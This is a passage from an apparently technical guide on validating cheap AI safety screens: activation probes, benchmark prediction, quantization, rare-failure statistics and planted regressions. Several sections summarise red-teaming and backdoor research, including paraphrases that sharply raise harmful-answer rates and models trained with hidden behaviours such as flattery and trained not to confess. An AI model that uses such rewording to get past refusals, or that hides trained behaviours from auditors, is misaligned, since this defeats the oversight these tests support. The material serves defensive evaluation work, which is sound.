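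The paper reports testing more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies and finding "high consistency" with the safety rankings from conventional attacks. Its figures show close agreement within subsets of the models, but its appendix does not support the claim for the whole group. The appendix lists overall safety scores for 36 models and both ratios for 35 of them. For those 35, the average of the two ratios, which the paper prescribes as the score, has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with overall safety. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the third-highest safety score on the list and the lowest activation score. On these numbers, a team should not use the method to compare unrelated models.

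The same appendix allows a rough check of Beyer and colleagues' result on models of up to 72 billion parameters. The column labelled "None" appears to give each model's safety score without any attack. Its rank correlation with the overall score is about 0.5, far below 0.94. The check is rough because the overall score summarises many separate tests, rather than counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds. The two Llama 2 models also score worse in the "None" column than under most attacks, which suggests that the columns differ in more than the attack. Still, the low correlation is a reason for a team to check the plain-request result on its own system before relying on it.

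N-GLARE looks more promising for successive versions of one model. Lin and colleagues trained a single base model towards either safe or harmful answers, varying which parts of the model the training could alter. The activation measures generally moved with the rates of refusals and unsafe answers. In 74% of the runs that trained for safety, the separation between attacks and refusals changed before the refusal rate did, by a median of 4.4 steps. The paper presents the method as an early warning for this reason. But the separation changed before the rate of unsafe answers in 45% of runs and after it in 48%, so it gave no consistent warning of the outcome that matters most.

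The claim that this test takes under 1% of the compute of conventional testing also leaves out some of the work. Lin and colleagues counted each pass through the model as one token (a word or part of a word), although the pass has to read the whole conversation up to that point. They used attack conversations collected beforehand and didn't count the compute needed to produce them. Reusing old attacks does save compute, but a team could do that without reading activations, by replaying the stored conversations, having the new version write the last reply, and judging that reply. This would take more compute than a single pass but far less than running the attacks afresh.

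The choice of stored attacks also affects the result. Rankings based on four different collections of attack conversations had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, so on average about 23% of model pairs changed order between two collections. Measuring activations also can't detect failures in safeguards outside the model. If an engineer accidentally disables the filter that checks finished answers, the activations stay the same.

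### Predicting one benchmark from others

Developers often have scores from tests they run anyway, such as mathematics and coding benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) studied how well such scores can predict a model's results on tests it has not been given. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing ones.

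It uses a technique from recommender systems, which predict a viewer's rating of a film from other ratings. BenchPress first converts percentages to a scale that stretches the regions near 0 and 100, since going from 98% to 99% usually takes more improvement than going from 50% to 51%. It then puts the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts each missing score as:

overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

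The offsets describe the model's general strength and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The program also learns two numbers for each model (u₁ and u₂) and two for each benchmark (v₁ and v₂). With these, it can predict a higher score on some kinds of test than the model's general strength would suggest. Using more than two numbers for each made the predictions worse.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. With five well-chosen benchmarks as probes, it fell to 3.93 points. The second figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the probes on the same data they used to measure it and counted each probe's own score as a prediction with zero error.

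BenchPress was also tested in a way closer to real use, on 27 models released between January and November 2025. For each one, it was fitted only to older models, given five of the new model's scores at random, and used to predict the others. The median error was 4.83 points. With ten revealed scores it was 2.57, but revealed scores again counted as perfect predictions. One of the 27 models had only 21 scores, so ten were almost half of its total.

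Almost none of this evidence concerns safety. Only one of the 133 benchmarks is labelled as a safety test, the safety part of an evaluation suite called OLMES. Five others measure hallucination or factual accuracy. The safety test was the hardest to match with another benchmark. A typical benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of its closest match, while the safety test's closest match, a coding benchmark called HumanEval, reached only 0.62. One benchmark can't show how predictable safety tests are in general, but the result fits Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that even different kinds of safety vary separately.

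The predictions are also too rough for a pre-merge decision. BenchPress can give each prediction a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time, but these ranges are about 27 points wide, which is too wide to help a team with a one-point margin. An update in August 2026 nearly doubled the number of benchmarks, to 253, but reduced the median error only slightly, to 4.43 points.

Even a much more precise version could miss a prompt edit that weakens refusals, because the system's mathematics and coding scores may not change. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can show where a model fails.

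BenchPress is better suited to planning the evaluation of a new model. If a few early scores suggest that the model is much stronger than its predecessor, the developer can run the most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities first.

### Running the same test on a cheaper copy of the model

A team can keep the same items, attacks and judge and save money on computation through batching (processing several items at once) or quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits). Neither is meant to change the model's behaviour, but quantization rounds the numbers, which can affect answers.

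In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on two tests of social bias, BBQ, which uses only text, and BBQ-V, which uses images. They tested three open models on about 2,000 questions from each. Their baseline ran each model at 16-bit precision, one question at a time. The table gives the range across the six combinations of model and test.

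| Method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Energy use compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | −0.35 to +0.25 | 0.22 to 1.15 times |
| 8-bit numbers | −0.75 to +0.40 | 1.79 to 4.26 times |
| 4-bit numbers | −7.05 to +1.10 | 0.83 to 1.14 times |

Batching was clearly the best of these. It barely changed the results, shortened every run, and saved energy in five of the six combinations. The 8-bit models were also accurate, but they used more energy than the originals and in the worst case took 8.2 times as long. These results probably depend on the hardware and software, and the researchers used only one set-up, so a team should measure the saving before accepting any loss of accuracy for it.

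Average accuracy stayed about the same with batching and 8-bit numbers, but with 4-bit numbers it fell in five of the six combinations. Accuracy on some kinds of question changed more than the average. Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous, so the right response is to say that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The other half supply the missing facts. On the ambiguous questions, the accuracy of the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by 9.1 points, and the share of its responses that showed bias rose by 4.7 points. Its accuracy hardly changed on the questions that supply the facts.

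Gemma 4 12B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy held steady on ambiguous questions but fell 14.4 points on questions that could be answered from the text. The share of biased responses to those answerable questions also fell, by 3.3 points, so anyone looking only at bias would have thought the model had improved.

A pre-merge check still works if rounding affects the old and new versions equally. But the effect of rounding differed so much between models and types of question that a team can't assume it will stay the same after more training. The team should run several past changes at both precisions and check whether the differences between versions agree. If users will receive the 4-bit model, the team should test that model regardless.

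### What each substitute can stand for

| Substitute | Can stand for | Cannot stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | A rough ranking of models by resistance to attack, and a direct check that ordinary refusals still work | The attack success rate itself, or resistance to disguised requests after an edit |
| Activations | Possibly the direction in which training is moving one model's safety | A ranking of unrelated models, or the effect of filters outside the model |
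| Scores on other benchmarks | A rough estimate of a new model's capabilities | A safety score, or a small difference between two versions |
| Larger batches | The same test at normal speed, after a brief check on the team's own system | Tests the team has left out |
| A 4-bit copy | A product that itself uses 4-bit numbers | The bias results of the original model |

For most teams, plain requests sent through the whole system in large batches are the most sensible starting point. They are cheap, they include the effects of prompts and filters, and each failure is a real harmful answer that an engineer can read. Plain requests can miss weaknesses that attacks would expose, but a team can partly cover this gap by storing a few successful attacks of each type from the last full run and replaying them on both the old and new versions.

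## Failures too rare for a small test to see

A screen of a few hundred requests will usually miss very rare failures, but these still matter when a system is widely used. A system that gives dangerous help once in 10,000 requests and receives a million requests a day gives about 100 dangerous answers daily.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose each trial, meaning one request and its answer, fails with probability p, and the trials are independent. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

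P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of trials, a test of 100 trials has about a 10% chance of finding it. The chance is 63% with 1,000 trials and about 95% with 3,000. A run of 1,000 trials contains one failure on average, but some runs contain two or three and 37% contain none.

### What a clean screen rules out

After a screen with no failures, a team can turn the question round and ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the rate to find is the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

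p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. The last two columns of the table show how often systems with known failure rates would pass the same screen with no failures.

| Trials, all clean | Upper 95% bound | Clean result if the true rate is 1% | Clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 61% | 95% |
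| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A screen of 50 trials with no failures is good evidence that the system doesn't fail 10% of the time, but a system that fails once in 100 requests would usually pass it. After 200 trials with no failures, a 1% failure rate is unlikely. After 1,000, the team can rule out a 1% rate, but the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in every million requests. These limits apply only to requests like those in the screen.

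In a pre-merge check, the same number also limits how much worse the change can have made the system, because the failure rate can't have risen by more than its new value. If the team's margin for some severe failure is half a percentage point, it needs about 600 clean trials to rule out a safety regression. The rule applies to the full suite too. A clean run of 4,000 items still allows a failure rate of 0.075%, and both tests will usually miss a failure much rarer than that. Their agreement is then no evidence that the system is safe. (The same arithmetic limits what a team can learn about the screen itself from a small number of known regressions.)

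### More prompts or more repeats

The formula treats all trials as interchangeable, but repeating a prompt can reveal different failures from adding a new one. Repetition can reveal a failure that appears only sometimes, while a new prompt can reveal a weakness on a subject that the other prompts don't cover.

Suppose a change gives a system an average failure rate of 0.1%, and the team can make at most 1,000 calls to the model. The failures might be intermittent, with one prompt in ten failing 1% of the time, or concentrated, with one prompt in 1,000 failing every time. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

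| How the team spends 1,000 calls | Intermittent failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 63% | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 62% | 10% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 48% | 1% |

Running each prompt ten times wastes few calls when failures are intermittent and widespread. When failures are concentrated in a few prompts, it wastes nine of every ten calls, because they produce an answer the team has already seen. If the team can draw as many new prompts as it likes, running each prompt once is always at least as good for finding a first failure, because a prompt that has just passed is, if anything, less likely than a new one to be a weak spot.

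New prompts are also better for estimating the average failure rate. With T calls in total and M calls per prompt, the variance of the estimate is:

(M × variance between prompts + variance within prompts) / T

Raising M increases the variance whenever prompts differ from one another. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of this form for a different measurement and also concludes that one response per prompt is best. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Calling the model three times on each item gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new items first, then new prompt wordings once the items ran out.

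Repeating each prompt is useful when a team has no more prompts to add. Suppose a suite has only 100 prompts about one severe harm, and a change makes ten of them each fail 5% of the time. One call per prompt would catch at least one failure 40% of the time, and ten calls per prompt would do so 99% of the time. Repeats are also useful when a prompt fails once on the new version and not on the old one. Running it another 50 times on both helps show whether the change is responsible.

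### What repeated sampling has found

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Both tests used the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-Bench. The shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. A judge model labelled each answer, which scored 1 if safe, 0.5 if it did not clearly refuse a harmful request, and 0 if harmful or incoherent. The deep test took 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer at two higher temperatures.

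The models' average scores on the shallow test ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. On the deep test, all four failed some of the time, and in many more risk categories than on the shallow test. The share of prompts with no failures fell for every model. The detection formula predicts much of this, since a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three trials in a row but only a 13% chance of passing 100. Estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

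Broadwater concludes that repeated sampling changes how models compare, but the study gives exact deep-test figures for only two models, and those two stay in the same order.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow score | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| All failures, deep test | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Harmful answers only, deep test | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The gap between GPT-OSS and Gemma grew from about one point on the shallow test to nearly twelve on the deep one. Repetition can't be the main reason, because the expected average is the same with three answers per prompt as with 100. If we apply the shallow scoring rule to the labels from the deep test, GPT-OSS scores about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88, well below their shallow scores. With three answers to each of 90 prompts, chance would typically move a score by less than 0.02, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

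The gap between the two models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, while most of Gemma's were answers that didn't explicitly refuse. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS counting every failure, but 11 times as often excluding incoherent answers.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports that several models changed rank under repeated sampling, but gives no ranking to support this. Its shallow test had already set one model apart, with failures in about 32% of its answers, against 7% to 11% for the other three. All three answers were safe in 82% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. This is closer to the concentrated pattern, where testing new prompts reveals more failures than repeating the same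 ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models' ranking can change with more samples, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B until about 1,000 samples per request, but on more by 10,000 (74% against 64%).

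These figures give the share of requests that *ever* get a harmful answer, which can only grow with more samples. This share measures the risk from a user who keeps trying, whereas the average failure rate measures the risk from a typical request. The share is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly labels one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, then with 10,000 samples per request, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would appear to fail at least once.

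Many intermittent failures are much easier to find. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt by one answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. When a model complied at least once, the expected number of tries before it did so had a median of two and was five or fewer in 69% of cases. These figures exclude failures too rare to appear in the study, but repeating borderline prompts even a few times still seems worthwhile.

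When the full suite gives an attack many tries per prompt and the screen gives it only one or two, a team needs to know how failures are spread across prompts to predict the full result. Suppose an average of 1% of attempts succeed. If every prompt has that same 1% chance, 100 tries on each will break about 63% of the prompts. If 1% of prompts always break and the rest never do, 100 tries will still break only 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates this spread by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the number of successes and attempts on each prompt. The method makes more attempts on the prompts where success seems rarest, since those determine what happens over many tries. Its forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per prompt.

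### Forecasting from near-failures

Each answer in an ordinary screen is a pass or a fail, so two systems with no failures look the same even if one came much closer to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It can be above zero even if every answer so far has been a refusal.
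2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 should reach the top score and about one in 100 the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, n. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns that score back into a probability.

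The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel type, which makes the extreme end of this plot approximately straight.

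Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line passes through a score of −2.6 at one query in 100 and −2.3 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 21,000 of getting the harmful answer, so the test would almost certainly show no failures. The line rises by 0.3 with each tenfold increase in queries, so it reaches −1.7 at one query in 100,000. At that score, the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the harmful answer about once in 240 tries.

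Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecast underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

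A factor of ten is a lenient margin, and some forecasts were off by far more. Across all sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of a thousand or more on average.

Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities is slow, so in most of these tests the researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it doesn't count other answers that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

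Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure the real probabilities faster. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead. They use its activations to judge which partly written answers seem most likely to end in the rare failure, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards those.

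### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This is a strong assumption for a safety test, because attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working. Even a test set built from recent user traffic may miss requests that a new product feature attracts.

The forecast can fail even if the assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast will usually be too low when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest and the test set contains no such queries. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. By the detection formula, a random test of 44 prompts would include at least one attack only 13% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time. If the test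 misses the attacks, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts and contains no information about the optimised ones.

They also tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset's moderation records marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use the method on real traffic, although the factors somewhat overstate the usual error. The test sets had only 44 prompts, and each factor comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was least accurate.

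Rewording a request can matter as much as changing its subject. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Repeating the original wording thousands of times would probably have produced no harmful answers. The researchers also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

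Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, the models could no longer give usable replies after the first attempt, but a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about three. This could help a developer who is already training a model, but it would be an odd step for one who has only edited a system prompt.

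For a pre-merge check, the elicitation probabilities may be more useful than the forecast. A team can compare the highest ones for the old and new versions on the same queries. If these rise from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the change has probably weakened the system's refusals, even though a screen of 300 requests would usually find no failures in either version. The team should still read some complete answers, because a shortcut score can miss a failure that starts later in the text. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from one model in the password game, and 388 leaked the password. In 170 of those, the leak came only after the first token, the only one their score measured.

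## Designing the comparison

Because most published evidence compares unrelated models, a team has to run its own study to fill in the fourfold table for its screen. Medical researchers run the same kind of study when they compare a cheap test, such as a scan, with a more reliable one, such as a biopsy, and have found many ways that poor design can make the cheap test look more accurate than it is. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report of such a study should contain, most of which apply to a safety screen with little change.

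### What to decide before seeing results

The team should first write down the margin that counts as a safety regression and the screen's pass mark, which is the result that separates a pass from a flag. Anyone who sets these after seeing the results can choose values that hide the screen's misses. Suppose the screen passes a change that raises the full-suite attack success rate by 1.2 percentage points. This is a miss if the margin is one point, but moving the margin to 1.25 points would turn it into a correct pass. Under STARD, researchers should report, for both tests, which cut-offs they fixed in advance and which they chose by exploring the data.

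The team also needs a rule for runs that don't finish. If a timeout would block the engineer from merging in normal use, the study should count it as a flag. Leaving out these runs would bias the study if broken changes cause more timeouts than working ones.

Finally, the team should state the claim it wants to test, such as "the screen catches at least 90% of safety regressions". Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study without a specific hypothesis may invite "generous interpretation" of its results. The claim also determines how many regressions the study needs to include.

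### Choosing the changes and running the tests

The study should use changes like those the screen will face. The simplest way is to take every change from a given period, or a random sample of them, so that prompt edits, filter updates and new rounds of training appear in their usual proportions. Asking engineers to nominate interesting examples would skew the sample, because they tend to remember the dramatic ones.

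Medical evidence suggests that the design of a comparison affects how accurate a test appears. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* examined 487 evaluations of medical tests and found only one with no design deficiencies. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which, for a safety screen, is the odds that a regression gets flagged multiplied by the odds that a harmless change passes. For a screen with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the ratio is (80/20) × (95/5), or 76. The paper found ratios about 1.5 times as high in studies that did not take patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in those that collected data retrospectively.

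Neither test's result should influence how the other is run or scored. This is easy with automated tests, but people often settle borderline answers, and a reviewer who knows that the screen flagged a change may judge its answers more harshly. The model should also generate new answers for each test, even if the screen's 300 items come from the full suite's 4,000. If evaluators ran the suite once and took the screen's result from those 300 answers, a lucky answer would improve both scores, and the tests would agree more often than they do in practice.

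Every change also needs the same full suite, whether or not the screen flags it. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) describe a problem with a study of a simple arm-straightening test for elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone the others seven to ten days later, but 181 patients who passed also had X-rays. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have found in the other patients who passed, the test's negative predictive value fell below the desired 97%. A team would make a similar mistake if it ran the full suite only on flagged changes and took a month without user complaints as proof that a passed change was harmless.

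The team should use older changes to choose the screen's items and pass mark, and save the newest for one final check. Suppose it tries ten candidate screens on 20 known regressions, and each screen has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one screen will catch 19 or more of the 20, an apparent sensitivity of at least 95%. On new regressions, that screen would still catch only 80% on average.

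Saving the newest changes for the final check is better than choosing some at random, because the screen will have to work on future changes. A random split could also put nearly identical drafts of the same change in both the final check and the data used to build the screen. If the team adjusts the screen after the final check, the next check will need new changes.

### How many regressions the study needs

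The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on the number of safety regressions in the study, and adding harmless changes does not improve it. If the screen catches all n independent regressions, a team can claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90% when 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05, which takes at least 29 regressions. The rule of three follows the same reasoning. The table also gives the number needed if the screen misses one or two.

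| Claim, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Sensitivity of at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good screen can fall short of these requirements. One with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 regressions, so a team that wants to show 90% sensitivity should plan for considerably more than 29. It should also fix the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding regressions until the figures look good will sometimes succeed with a poor screen.

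If only 2% of changes are safety regressions, a team would have to run the full suite on about 1,450 ordinary changes to find 29 regressions, about 2,950 to find 59, and about 15,000 to find 299. Few teams can do that, so most will have to add regressions from elsewhere. Specificity is much easier to measure because harmless changes are plentiful. With 200 harmless changes, a specificity estimate of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

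Adding regressions to the study makes its negative predictive value meaningless for ordinary changes, because that value depends on how common regressions are. The team should instead calculate it from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the rate of regressions among the team's ordinary changes.

### Where to find more regressions

The most realistic test cases are changes that the team merged and later had to undo because they made the system less safe. The team can also use old versions that it rejected before merging. In both cases, it has to rebuild the old version and the one before it, then rerun the quick and full evaluations on each, and it should expect to lose many candidates. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) began with 1,179 apparent bug fixes from five open-source programs and could reproduce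 and isolate only 357 of the faults. AI systems can be even harder to rebuild, because a supplier may have withdrawn the model that the old version used.

How the team discovered each regression also affects the result. If an earlier screen caught it, the current one probably will too, so a sample of rejected versions will tend to overstate sensitivity. A regression that the earlier screen passed and users reported later is probably harder than average to catch. But the team may have added an item to the screen after that incident, and a catch by the current screen would then prove very little.

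A team that still has too few regressions can make some by weakening its system. It might delete a safety paragraph from the system prompt, loosen a content filter, or mix harmful answers into the training data. The team then has to run the full suite on every weakened version to confirm that it is a safety regression.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Software engineers have used mutation testing for decades. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small planted error, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" sign in place of a "greater than" sign. The mutation score of a set of tests is the share of these copies, called mutants, that it detects. The method rests on the assumption that tests that detect mutants will also detect real faults.

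Just and colleagues tested this with their 357 real faults and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they checked whether the developers' tests caught more mutants when they included a test that exposed the fault. They did for 73% of the faults. For 63 of the other 95, the researchers found no obvious type of small edit that would produce a suitable mutant. A high mutation score is therefore useful evidence overall, but it is weak evidence about some kinds of real fault.

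Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Planted faults could therefore make a screen look worse than it is, as well as better.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared two ways of planting faults in machine-learning models. One alters the training data or the training program and then trains the model again. The other alters a model that has already been trained, for example by adding noise to its weights. The researchers compared the resulting mutants with 86 real faults, training each version five times to allow for randomness, and measured the match in two ways:

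- Coupling strength is the chance that a test input which exposes the planted fault also exposes the real one.
- Overlap is the share of inputs exposing both faults, out of all the inputs that expose at least one.

Faults planted before training were more realistic on both measures. Most types had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the highest median was about 0.6. But their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so even these faults usually caused failures on different inputs from the real ones. Faults in the data were harder to imitate than faults in the training program. The study covered classification models, so its exact figures may not apply to language models.

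These results suggest that a team should imitate mistakes its engineers could make, at the stage where they would make them. If engineers mostly edit prompts, the team should plant bad prompt edits. Each fault planted before training needs a new training run, and Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which planting faults without retraining was 60 to 150 times faster. A team could retrain a few versions to check whether those made without retraining give similar results.

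Evidence from language models also shows how much the planting method can affect detection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They taught each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

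Averaged across the sets of tools it used, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. The best tool also depended on the combination. The agent reached 86.6% on the easiest models with a tool that generated varied text for the model to continue, but no tool gave it more than a 2.1-point advantage on the hardest. Identifying a hidden behaviour is a different task from passing or failing a change, but a team comparing two screens may similarly choose the one that happens to suit its method of planting regressions if it plants them all the same way.

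Sheshadri and colleagues add that they planted each bad behaviour with narrow, explicit training, which may make their models easier to investigate than ones whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. A regression that arises by accident during a long training run might leave fewer clues.

Using several planting methods also brings the effective sample size closer to the number of versions tested. Suppose a team makes 60 weakened versions using six methods, ten versions each. If the screen's results on versions made by the same method have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 versions carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 11, independent regressions, which is too few to support even the 90% claim.

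### Why obvious regressions inflate sensitivity

A screen catches large regressions more easily than small ones, so a study full of large ones will overstate the screen's sensitivity. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. It arises, for example, when they test a new scan on patients with advanced cancer and then use it to look for early tumours.

Suppose a screen measures the effect of each change with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The margin is one point, and the screen flags any measured rise of at least 1.5 points. It will catch 46% of regressions with a true rise of 1.4 points, 93% of three-point regressions, and practically all ten-point regressions. If half the real regressions are 1.4-point rises and the other half are three-point rises, the screen's sensitivity is about 70%. But in a study of 59 planted versions, each ten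 points worse than the original, the screen would almost certainly miss none, and the team would then claim a sensitivity of at least 95%.

The choice of harmless changes can inflate specificity in the same way. This screen passes 93% of changes that have no effect, but only 76% of those that raise the rate by 0.8 points, an increase still within the margin. A study whose harmless changes were all trivial edits would underestimate the number of false alarms.

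The Catalog of Bias entry *Spectrum bias* reports consistent evidence that medical studies overstate both sensitivity and specificity when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. In the review of 487 evaluations, studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls inflated their results most, with a diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times as high. If a screen's specificity stayed at 95%, an increase that large would make a true sensitivity of 80% look like 95%. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the bias is less certain than its direction.

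A team can reduce this problem by planting milder faults. If deleting a whole safety section raises the attack success rate by ten points, deleting one sentence might raise it by two. The report should then give the number of regressions and misses for each size of rise, just as medical researchers who follow STARD report how severe their patients' disease was. It should also list real and planted regressions separately. If the screen caught 20 of 20 planted regressions and five of nine real ones, a combined figure of 86% would hide the lower catch rate on real regressions, which matters more.

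### Correcting for misses that nobody looked for

Planted regressions help when real ones are scarce, but the best evidence of what a screen misses comes from running the full suite on some of the changes it passes in normal use. Because the team tests a much smaller share of these changes than of the flagged ones, it has to correct for the difference to avoid verification bias.

In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, the screen flags 160 of 200 regressions and misses 40. If the team runs the full suite on all 650 flagged changes and on a random tenth of the 9,350 that passed, it will find, on average, four of the 40 misses.

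| | Safety regression | Harmless change | Full-suite runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed (one in ten checked) | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Sensitivity calculated directly from this table is 160 / 164, or 98%, but the true figure is 80%. Specificity comes out at 931 / 1,421, or 66%, when it is really 95%. The table makes the screen look better at catching regressions and worse at passing harmless changes than it is, because it includes every change the screen flagged but only a tenth of those it passed.

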